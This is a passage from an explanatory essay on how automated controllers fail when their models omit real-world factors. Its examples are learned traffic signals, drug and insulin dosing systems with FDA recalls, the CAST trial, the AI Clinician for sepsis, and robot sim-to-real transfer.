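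*Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) measures such a failure. The researchers trained policies in the traffic simulator CityFlow, with a separate learner at each junction, and tested the best ones in another simulator, SUMO. In SUMO they made the cars slower to accelerate, brake and set off, to imitate a wet or icy road. The results below are for a network of three junctions.

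| | Training (CityFlow) | Rain (SUMO) | Snow (SUMO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Normal braking (m/s²) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Emergency braking (m/s²) | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Delay in setting off (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average travel time (s) | 121 | 310 | 473 |
| Average travel time after correction (s) | – | 263 | 456 |
| Trips completed, without correction | 5,560 | 4,784 | 4,297 |

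Snow would lengthen journeys under any controller, because a car takes 20 seconds to reach 10 m/s in it, compared with 5 seconds in the training simulator. The 352 extra seconds therefore overstate the delay caused by the policy's wrong assumptions. We can't tell by how much, because Turnau and colleagues don't report how well a policy trained in snow from the start would have done.

Their correction extends a method from robotics called grounded action transformation, which changes what happens in the simulator during training. Suppose the policy gives the eastbound lanes a green light. One neural network, trained on data from the test environment, predicts how many vehicles each lane would then hold in the rain. Another, trained on data from the simulator, predicts which action would produce that result in the simulator. The simulator then carries out that action instead of the original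 one, so the policy trains on outcomes closer to those in the test environment.

Turnau and colleagues gave both networks information about neighbouring junctions, since the queue at one depends on what the next one releases. As a result, the substitute action at one junction was based on its neighbours' planned actions, and became invalid if the simulator replaced those at the same moment. The team therefore corrected the junctions in alternation, or corrected each one at random with a probability of one in three. The random method worked slightly better and gave the figures in the table.

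The correction closed about a quarter of the gap in rain but only 5% in snow. On a larger network of 16 junctions, it closed 10 to 12% in both conditions. One likely reason for the limited improvement is that the simulator can only swap one choice of green light for another, and no choice makes cars on a dry road move like cars on ice. These figures are favourable because they average the best point in each of six training runs, chosen by performance in the test environment.

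Turnau and colleagues used a simulator as the "real" world in this study so that others could reproduce the results. This meant they decided in advance how that world would differ from the model. When it snows in the simulator, drivers don't stay at home, slide through red lights or miss signals covered in snow.

### Which omissions matter most

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same university, also uses a second simulator in place of the real world, but introduces one kind of difference at a time. The controller's readings could be wrong, its commands could take effect late or break the local rules on signal sequences, the traffic could move differently, or the authorities could care about something other than the training reward. The team tested 33 settings on ten networks modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China. Before introducing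 any difference, they adjusted the two simulators until average travel times agreed to within 20 seconds, so larger gaps come mainly from the difference being tested.

Delays between a command and the light changing hurt performance the most. Many real signals display a countdown, and a change takes effect only when the countdown ends. With delays of 20 to 60 seconds, a policy trained without delay responds to queues that will have changed by the time the light does. Training with the delay helped little, but methods that predicted the traffic at the moment of the change closed most of the performance gap, even when the actual countdown was longer than the 20 seconds used in the prediction.

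The worst individual results came from restricted detection. In a one-hour simulation of a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, the learned policy had an average travel time of 118 seconds when it received counts for the whole approach, and 2,333 seconds when the detectors covered only the last 100 m before the stop line. A fixed plan that uses no detectors averaged 183 seconds. MaxPressure, a simple rule that gives the green to the movement with the greatest difference between the queues before and after the junction, averaged 123 seconds with the same 100 m of detection. Those readings were therefore enough to run the junction well, but the policy had learned to depend on the missing ones.

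Real detectors often cover less than 100 m. The engineering handbooks that Al Rafi and colleagues consulted give ranges of a few metres to about 35 m for induction loops and roughly 60 m for cameras. Al Rafi and colleagues also cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway loops in which a quarter sent no data at all and the others lost an average of 29% of their measurements. Yet the same 100 m limit at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, raised travel time only from 143 to 179 seconds, so the type of fault is a poor guide to how much harm it will do at a particular site.

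The effects of the remedies also varied between networks. At Bullhead City, a program that estimated the true counts from the restricted ones brought travel time back down to 127 seconds. But at a quiet junction in Ingolstadt, training on deliberately corrupted readings made the policy much worse at handling slightly noisy ones, and the gap grew from 9 to 78 seconds. Al Rafi and colleagues found no method that helped on every network and setting, except for problems with the timing or sequence of commands.

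They also found a fault in one of their own objectives, which defined unfairness as the difference between the numbers of vehicles served from different approaches. A policy that brought the whole junction to a standstill scored better than one that shared the green time fairly, because no approach was served more than any other. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting.

The benchmark leaves out pedestrians and lane closures. It also leaves out most collisions, since SUMO turns most would-be crashes into emergency stops. Al Rafi and colleagues count near misses instead, but only those in which one vehicle closes on another from behind, so they would not count a tractor caught in front of the cross traffic.

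### Traffic that differs from the training traffic

A policy can also fail in good weather with perfect detectors if drivers' destinations change. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained two controllers for an imaginary four-way junction in SUMO, one on a single pattern of demand and the other on that pattern and two more. They compared both with actuated control, a common method that extends or ends a green light based on detector readings, and retuned the actuated signal for every test.

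On the traffic pattern that both controllers had trained on, each cut average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement. On a very different pattern, the narrowly trained controller caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic. The controller trained on more patterns still did better than actuated control on most movements, though it made two left turns slightly slower. Only 60 vehicles an hour made each of those turns, so they had little effect on an objective based on total delay. The test was also easier for this controller, because one of its extra training patterns resembled the new pattern much more closely than the shared one did.

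In *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. Policies trained on morning traffic with fixed proportions of turning vehicles cut peak travel time from 384 seconds under a fixed signal plan to between 250 and 266. Late in the evening, with less than half the traffic, travel time under the same policies was 130 to 136 seconds, slightly worse than the fixed plan's 129. The researchers suggest that such policies memorise a timetable instead of responding to the queues. When they varied the turning proportions during training, two of three versions beat the fixed plan in the evening and the third matched it.

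Neither study tests the clearance time. Huang and colleagues keep the yellow and all-red times fixed and simulate only four-wheeled vehicles. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to control signals in simulations where every change has 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of all-red. The tractor still gets the same 2 seconds of all-red, however well such a controller manages the queues.

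### Results from real streets

Most published improvements come from simulation, even when a paper's title suggests otherwise. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports 5 to 20% less delay than actuated control in a simulated corridor based on data from Coral Gables, Florida. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) reports 34% less delay in a simulation of a junction in Kuwait.

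Zou and colleagues report one of the few measured street deployments of a learned controller. Their model reads a written description of the traffic and chooses the next green light. It controls ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city, and more than 55,000 drivers use those junctions each day. In a six-week comparison with human operators, the average queue was 31.3 under the model and 34.5 under the operators, a reduction of 9%. The longest queue was 48.1 under the model and 50.3 under the operators. The operators' working time fell from over two hours to about half an hour.

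Such figures depend heavily on the comparison. In one of their simulations, the same model cut travel time by 40% compared with a fixed plan but by only 1.5% compared with MaxPressure. The street trial showed an improvement on human operators but did not show whether a simple rule would have done as well. Zou and colleagues add that the trial's limited access and scale prevented them from studying drivers' reactions or how often the language model makes erratic decisions.

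A better-known American case is the Hub, a complicated junction in San Anselmo, California, where a new controller took over in August 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), the system tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best of the permitted signal plans. This is closer to planning with a model than to following a policy learned in advance. The department reports about 30% less time spent at the junction and a combined saving of 91 hours, but gives no travel times before or after the change.

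Governing, a magazine about state and local government, traces the figure of over 30% to an initial analysis by the supplier, Roundabout Technologies, and says it applies to waiting times at peak hours. The town's public works director puts the saving at more than 90 hours a day for 65,000 vehicles, or about 5 seconds per vehicle. If those 5 seconds were 30% of the all-day average wait, drivers at the county's most congested junction would previously have waited only about 17 seconds, so the percentage probably applies only to peak hours.

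Early results from another AI system, on Highway 68 in Monterey County, California, are even narrower. A letter to the county's transportation agency, TAMC (2026), quotes the agency's staff as finding better travel times "in the prime direction of traffic flow" during peak commutes. These results leave out drivers going the other way and drivers waiting on side roads, who could lose time for the same reason as the left-turning vehicles in the simulation by Kwesiga and colleagues.

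## What do automated drug-dosing systems leave out?

The drug-dosing program in Smith's example needs a figure for how fast a patient absorbs the drug. If a pump delivers the drug straight into a vein, there is no absorption step, and the right dose depends mainly on how fast the body removes the drug. Much dosing software is based on a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-stirred tank. The drug flows in from the pump, and the kidneys or liver remove it.

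### When clearance changes

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug each hour. The level in the blood stops changing when the body removes the drug as fast as the pump supplies it, so

steady concentration = infusion rate ÷ clearance.

Suppose a doctor wants a drug level of 10 mg/L. An infusion of 60 mg/h maintains that level if the patient's clearance is 6 L/h. Then a kidney injury halves the clearance to 3 L/h, or a new antibiotic does the same by blocking the liver enzyme that breaks the drug down. If the program still uses 6 L/h, it will keep infusing 60 mg/h and the level will climb to 20 mg/L, even though the pump delivers exactly the programmed dose.

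The drug level rises slowly. The half-life, which is the time the level takes to move halfway to its final value, equals 0.693 × volume ÷ clearance. With a volume of 30 L, the half-life is about 3.5 hours before the injury and 6.9 hours after it. The injury therefore doubles both the final level and the time the drug takes to approach it.

| Hours after clearance halves | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
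| Level (mg/L) | 10 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

A blood test after four hours would show 13.3 mg/L. A doctor would get the same reading if clearance had fallen only to 4.5 L/h, but several days earlier, since 60 ÷ 4.5 is also 13.3. In that case the correct infusion rate is 45 mg/h. But if clearance is really 3 L/h, the level will still rise to 15 mg/L at that rate, 50% above the doctor's target, and the correct rate is 30 mg/h. A second test four hours later, with the dose unchanged, would distinguish the two cases, because the level would be 15.5 mg/L if clearance were 3 L/h and still 13.3 mg/L if it were 4.5 L/h.

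Tests of kidney function have a similar delay. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. After a sudden kidney injury, creatinine takes hours or days to reach its new level, so a program that recalculates clearance from that morning's creatinine can still set the dose too high.

### How an automated insulin system doses

Insulin is harder to dose than the drug in this example because the right amount changes with meals and exercise. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures and coma. Too little for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, in which the body burns fat instead of glucose and the blood becomes dangerously acidic.

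An automated insulin system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control program. One widely used program, Control-IQ, runs on a pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) describes how it works. Breton and Kovatchev are both at the University of Virginia, which developed the algorithm.

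1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells every few minutes.
2. The program combines these readings with the pump's record of the insulin it has delivered, and predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead.
3. It adjusts the steady background supply of insulin. It reduces the supply if it predicts less than 112.5 mg/dL, stops it below 70 and increases it above 160.
4. If it predicts more than 180, it also calculates the extra dose that would bring glucose down to 110 and delivers 60% of that dose, at most once an hour.

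Suppose the program predicts a glucose level of 230 mg/dL for someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL for each unit of insulin, and no earlier dose is still working. The full correction is (230 − 110) ÷ 40 = 3 units, but the pump delivers 1.8.

The program cannot predict meals, so users must enter the carbohydrates they eat, as *The Impact of Different Types of Rice and Cooking* notes. They can also select a higher target range before exercise. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by diabetes specialists, Control-IQ counts every dose as active for five hours, and users cannot change this assumption. If the sensor signal is lost for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the user's preset doses.

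### Failures outside the glucose model

The prediction depends on the sensor reading and the pump's record of what it has delivered. Notices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describe several ways one or the other has been wrong, for reasons that have little to do with how the body handles glucose.

Some medicines distort a glucose sensor's reading. Many sensors contain an enzyme that turns glucose into hydrogen peroxide, and they measure the electric current the peroxide produces. Other substances that oxidise easily can add to that current. *Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Matsuyama, Meiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-year-old boy who received acetaminophen (paracetamol) through a vein after an appendix operation. An hour after the first dose, his sensor showed 171 mg/dL, while a blood test showed 95. Staff had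 switched his insulin pump to manual mode beforehand, and he did not become hypoglycaemic.

The boy used a different system, but the thresholds in Control-IQ show the danger. Control-IQ increases background insulin when it predicts a glucose level of 171 mg/dL and reduces it when it predicts 95. The boy's error was also greater when his glucose was lower, which is when extra insulin does the most harm. The size of the effect depends on the sensor and on how the patient takes acetaminophen. In an earlier study cited by Matsuyama and colleagues, a gram by mouth raised readings on the Dexcom G6, the sensor used with Control-IQ, by only about 3 mg/dL.

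FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G6 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2020) records that the G6 reads too high in patients taking hydroxyurea, a drug for some cancers and for sickle cell disease. The manufacturer told these patients not to base treatment decisions on the sensor. Interference can do harm even after it ends. *Dynamic Interference Testing* explains that if someone calibrates a sensor while a substance is raising its readings, later readings will be too low.

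Manufacturing faults have affected far more people. Abbott (2025) announced in November that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave falsely low readings, and traced the fault to one production line that had supplied about 3 million sensors in the United States. A falsely low reading leads a person to skip insulin or eat sugar, and would lead an automated pump to cut the insulin supply. By then Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide (57 in the United States) and seven deaths (none in the United States), which it called "potentially associated" with the fault. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries as of January. These figures cover all sensor users, including people who decide their own doses. A separate FDA recall concerned Libre 3 sensors that read too high.

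The pump's record of its deliveries can also be wrong. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) describes small tears in the internal tubing of some Omnipod 5 pods, which stick to the skin and hold both the insulin and the pump. Insulin leaked inside the pod, sometimes without setting off an alarm. The FDA reported a second recall that spring, for tears in the thin tube that enters the skin. In both cases, the program could count insulin as working in the body when it had never arrived.

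Gravity can have a similar effect. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026) explains that several generations of MiniMed pumps deliver too much insulin if the wearer raises them above the point where the tube enters the body, and too little if the wearer lowers them below it. Medtronic MiniMed's letter to customers, *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), calls the variation slight, but the FDA's record lists seizure, coma and death among the possible results. The company had found no complaints that it could attribute to the problem. Such complaints would be hard to identify because the pump's history does not record the extra insulin, so a patient or doctor looking back at an episode of hypoglycaemia would see only the intended dose.

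In another case, the unmodelled factor was a phone. In February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of its iPhone app, which displays information from its insulin pump and gives limited control of the pump. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the app could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system would restart it each time. Each cycle added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. Tandem issued a corrected version in March, warned in August that batteries might still be draining too fast, and released another version later that month.

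| Fault | Injuries reported | Deaths reported | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 sensors read too low | 860 | 7 | 7 January 2026 |
| Phone app drains the pump's battery | 224 | 0 | 15 April 2024 |
| Torn tubing inside Omnipod 5 pods | 476 | 0 | 17 April 2026 |
| Torn tube between Omnipod pods and the skin | 24 | 0 | 20 May 2026 |

The app's figure covers all reported injuries, while the others cover only serious ones. We can't calculate a rate of harm from these counts, because users don't report every injury and some reported injuries have other causes.

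### Benefits, and a rise in ketoacidosis

Randomised trials show that people using these systems control their glucose better. In a six-month trial with 168 participants aged 14 and over, which Breton and Kovatchev summarise, people using Control-IQ spent 11 percentage points more time, or about 2.6 hours more a day, between 70 and 180 mg/dL than people with a sensor and an ordinary pump. They also spent slightly less time below 70. A trial with 101 children found the same gain in time in range. Among 9,010 customers who used the system for a year, median time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6%, though this comparison had no control group and the customers were early adopters.

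Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, pooled 11 randomised trials of various systems with 901 young people. Time in the target glucose range increased by 11.5 percentage points overall, 19.7 at night and 8.5 during the day. The increase was probably larger at night because people rarely eat or exercise then, so the program is missing less information.

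Six of these trials, with 519 young people in total, reported ketoacidosis, with seven cases in the automated groups and one in the control groups. Steiman de Visser and colleagues calculate a rate 2.24 times as high in the automated groups (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42), yet their summary says the benefits came "without increasing adverse events". Eight cases are too few to establish whether automated dosing raises the risk, and reviews disagree on the count. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) reports no ketoacidosis in trials where the average age was under 18.

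A much larger study is consistent with the eight cases. In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues (2025) followed 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 at 250 diabetes centres, most of them for one to two and a half years. Those with automated systems had 1.74 cases of ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years, against 0.96 for those with a sensor and a pump that did not adjust itself. They also had fewer comas from low glucose, 0.62 against 0.91. This would mean about eight more cases of ketoacidosis and three fewer comas per thousand young people per year. Karges and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, but doctors and families chose who got which system, so some of the difference may reflect that choice.

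*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomised trials, found that investigators consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets (the tubing and the part that enters the skin) or to people not using the device as instructed, and not to the algorithm. Even if the algorithm was not at fault, patients have to use it with tubing that can fail. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a person whose tubing fails soon runs short of insulin. An automated pump might also delay discovery of the failure, because it responds to rising glucose by sending more insulin through the same faulty tubing while the user assumes that the system is handling the problem. Karges and colleagues recommend more training for users.

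### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Patients want to avoid comas now and blindness, kidney failure and early death later, and time in range is a stand-in for that goal. Doctors have good evidence that lower average glucose protects the eyes and kidneys, but cardiologists in the 1980s relied on a stand-in with much weaker support.

Heart attack survivors often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats very effectively. Doctors prescribed them widely, assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption.

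*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the deaths in a drug trial over an average of ten months. Patients first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% went on to the main comparison. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue the drug that had worked or take a placebo. Everyone in the drug group had therefore already responded well on the measure doctors were using.

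| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm or cardiac arrest | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% with the placebo, or one extra death for every 21 people treated. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, in April 1989. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that too after 17 of the 665 patients taking it died in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it.

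Echt and colleagues did not know why the drugs killed people. The usual explanation among cardiologists now is that the drugs also slow the electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle. In muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slower signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. As with diets that lower total cholesterol, the effect on the patient depended on how the treatment changed the measured quantity. No computer chose the doses in CAST, but a program that adjusted flecainide to minimise extra beats would have done very well on that measure even as the drug killed patients. More accurate heart monitors would not have prevented those deaths.

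### Learning doses from hospital records

A system can avoid a misleading stand-in by learning from deaths directly. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). They developed it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 from other American hospitals.

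The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as blood pressure, age and laboratory results. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a clustering program then sorted the blocks into 750 patient states, and the researchers sorted treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. They built a model of how sepsis develops by counting what happened to patients in each state after each treatment. The system received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died. A standard algorithm, policy iteration, found the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state by repeatedly calculating the value of the current choices and switching to better ones.

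On average, the resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses.

This finding has a weakness, because doctors respond to things that aren't in the records. Suppose one of the 750 states contains 200 patients, and 100 of them look gravely ill to the doctor at the bedside in a way that no variable captures. A high dose cuts the risk of death from 60% to 50% for these patients and from 20% to 10% for the others. The doctors give the high dose to 80 of the gravely ill patients and 20 of the others. Of the 100 patients who get the high dose, 42 die (40 + 2), and of the 100 who get the low dose, 28 die (12 + 16). A program that learned from these records would recommend the low dose, and more patients would die.

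Evaluating such a policy without trying it on patients is also hard. Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. A full 72-hour record contains 18 four-hour blocks. If doctors picked the recommended treatment half the time, independently in each block, only 1 in 262,144 records would match the policy throughout. The estimate can therefore depend on a small number of patients whose treatment happened to match closely.

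Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warned about this problem and about the simpler method of plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. On such a plot, a useless policy that never gives any drug would look like the best treatment. The patients whose treatment differs most from that policy are those who received the highest doses, and they were generally the sickest, so mortality rises with distance from the policy.

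Other critics, including Jeter, Josef and colleagues in a 2019 paper questioning whether the AI Clinician really learns optimal treatment, examined the system's recommendations for individual patients. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) simulated patients' progress under a model of the same type and compared it with their actual hospital stays. The model was biased towards predicting discharge, sometimes for patients who had not first come off vasopressors, which doctors would consider implausible. It may have recommended high vasopressor doses because of states in which few patients had received them. When a treatment is rare, a few chance survivals can make it look excellent, and the optimiser will then choose it.

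A lack of variety in treatment records may be a deeper obstacle. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) tested whether information about treatment helps a program predict changes in the severity of sepsis, and found that it made no significant difference. One explanation is that doctors treat similar patients too similarly for the effects of other doses to show up in the data.

In response to interest in their work, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave a fuller account of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They described the system as making "useful recommendations towards optimal treatment decisions", a more modest claim than the original paper's title. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included Komorowski, later defined four kinds of clearly hazardous decision in *Assuring the Safety of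 AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The AI Clinician made fewer decisions of three of these kinds than doctors did, with no significant difference in the fourth, and retraining it with penalties for such decisions made it safer still. These checks cover only hazards that someone has defined, and they do not address the problem of unrecorded factors.

Randomised trials avoid that problem because they assign treatments by chance. One large American trial bears on the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor, though it didn't test the system. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023) compared limited fluids and earlier vasopressors with generous fluids in 1,563 patients. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before they could go home, a difference that chance could easily explain.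 Doses tailored to each patient might still do better than either strategy.

In more recent work on sepsis, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to train a program to decide only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to the usual one. The program would have given the drug to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. In records from other hospitals, the odds of dying were about a fifth lower when the doctors' decisions agreed with the program's. This is again a comparison of past patients, although the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure. In an earlier randomised trial of vasopressin in 409 patients, Gordon, Mason and colleagues (2016) found no reduction in deaths, but they gave the drug in place of the usual vasopressor, not in addition to it.

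Learned dosing has advanced further with insulin, where the effect of a wrong dose shows up within hours. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to insulin doses set by an AI system or by senior doctors. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76% of the time with the system and 74% with the doctors, which met the trial's standard for showing that the system was no worse. The trial was large enough to compare glucose control but far too small to detect a difference in rare harms such as those in the recall notices.

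## What do robots and self-driving cars leave out?

Like learned traffic signals, robots that learn by trial and error do much of their training in simulators, which can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. This method has produced four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that beat human champions at racing. But a movement that works in the simulator can fail on a physical robot.

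*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, which includes errors in how a simulator models motion and sensor readings, from the performance gap. The performance gap for a particular policy is |J_sim − J_real|, where J is the policy's expected total discounted reward in each environment. A simulator can be badly wrong about the colour of the floor without affecting a robot that has no camera, but a small error can ruin a policy that has learned to exploit it. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore consider reducing the performance gap more important than perfecting the simulator, which they regard as impossible.

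### From a simulator's error to a failed movement

Contact is hard to simulate because materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, most simulators treat objects as rigid, give them simplified shapes, and reduce contact to a few points or springs.

Suppose a robot lifts a 0.5 kg bottle between two fingers. Friction has to support the bottle's weight of 4.9 newtons (N), so each finger must press with at least 4.9 ÷ (2μ) N, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.6 in the simulator, 4.1 N is enough, and a policy rewarded for gentle handling might learn to press with 4.5 N. If the real bottle is damp and μ is 0.4, each finger needs to press with 6.1 N, so the bottle slips out of the 4.5 N grip.

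Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force immediately. Real motors take time to respond, their gears have some slack, and the manufacturer's electronics may filter or limit a command before it reaches the motor. A battery's voltage also drops under heavy load, which weakens the motors during a jump, so a robot that clears a gap in simulation may fall short in reality. If an arm moving at 0.5 m/s responds to a stop command 0.1 seconds late, it travels 5 cm too far, which is enough to knock over a cup.

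The robot's own computer can add to the delay. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion policies, which produce a movement by refining it in many passes, often update only once or twice a second on robots' small onboard computers. At 1.5 updates a second, the same arm moves 33 cm between updates. One team condensed the process into a single pass and reached more than 60 updates a second, which reduces the distance to less than 1 cm. The delay can also grow while the robot works, because processors slow down when they overheat.

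Real sensor errors are often more regular than simulated ones. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each reading, whereas real errors depend on distance, lighting and the surface, and persist from one reading to the next. Suppose a simulated camera's distance readings are off by about 1 cm at random. A policy can average 25 readings and cut the typical error to 1 ÷ √25 = 0.2 cm. If a shiny surface makes the real camera read 1 cm too far every time, averaging doesn't help, and the gripper reaches too far and pushes the object over.

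Simulated people usually follow preset paths and react to the robot in simple ways. If they always step aside, a delivery robot can learn never to slow down, and it will then run into a real person who is looking at a phone.

Engineers create some of the gap themselves when they add safety mechanisms to the real robot but leave them out of the simulation. The real robot's software may prevent it from crossing set boundaries, or slow it to a halt if it loses its wireless connection. A policy trained without these mechanisms has not learned what to do when they override its commands.

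### Ways to narrow the gap

Engineers can fit the simulator to data, a process called system identification. They record the robot's movements, replay the same commands in the simulator, and adjust quantities such as mass, friction and delay until the simulated movements match the recorded ones. More than one set of values may fit. Suppose a robot pushes a crate with 10 N of force and the crate accelerates at 1 m/s². The crate could weigh 8 kg and meet 2 N of friction, or weigh 5 kg and meet 5 N. With a push of 20 N, the heavier crate would accelerate at 2.25 m/s² and the lighter one at 3 m/s², so a simulator that fits the original data can still be wrong about a harder push. Testing several forces would show which values are right. But if the crate's contents slide about, no values for mass and friction will reproduce its motion, because the simulator treats the crate as one solid block.

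Domain randomisation avoids the need for exact numbers by varying them during training, so the policy has to work across a range. If μ varies from 0.3 to 0.8, the robot learns to grip the bottle with at least 8.2 N, which is also enough for the damp bottle. But a grip this firm may crush a paper cup. The range is also a guess. An oily bottle with a μ of 0.2 would need 12.3 N, so it would slip out.

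Some policies adapt to current conditions instead of using one cautious setting for everything. In rapid motor adaptation, a neural network infers those conditions from the robot's recent movements, and the policy adjusts. A walking robot could adjust to slippery ground this way if its training included slippery ground.

Randomisation sometimes protects against a factor the simulator lacks. A drone that learned to recover from random shoves in a simulator without wind may still cope with a real gust. This protection is partly luck, because the shoves are brief and wind can blow steadily for an hour.

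Another remedy is to keep the simulator and train a neural network to correct it. The network learns the difference between the simulated and recorded movements, and engineers add its output to the simulator's prediction. Aljalbout and colleagues describe, for example, a network that supplies the aerodynamic forces missing from a standard model of a fast-flying drone. The correction for traffic signals that Turnau and colleagues tested is similar, but it changes the simulated action instead of the predicted result. Such a network can capture a mechanism that nobody has identified, but only if the mechanism affected the recordings, so a network trained only on flights in still air will not have learned the effects of gusts.

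Researchers also train policies on a mixture of simulated and real data. Real data reflect everything that affected the robot, including factors no one knew about, but they are slow and expensive to collect. They also contain few of the rare or dangerous events that matter most for safety. One refinement compares the two sources and gives less credit to simulated actions whose results differ from those on the real robot.

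Design choices can improve all of these methods. Depth images usually transfer to the real world better than colour images, because simulators reproduce shapes more accurately than lighting and texture. Slow movements transfer better than fast ones, because they leave more time to correct mistakes and are less sensitive to delays. However, a slower robot gets less done.

### Simulators learned from video

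Some newer simulators are neural networks trained on video, with no equations of motion. The network learns to generate the next frame from the earlier frames and an action, then uses its own output as input for the frame after that. Genie, for example, learned from unlabelled video to generate scenes that a user can control. Such a model can include cloth, liquids and cluttered rooms, which are hard to program, as long as they appear in the training videos.

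A learned simulator's assumptions are harder to inspect than a physics simulator's. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalises. If a simulated bottle slips too easily, an engineer can increase the friction coefficient, μ, in a physics simulator. A network trained on video has no single number for friction that the engineer can change, which also makes it harder to randomise friction during training.

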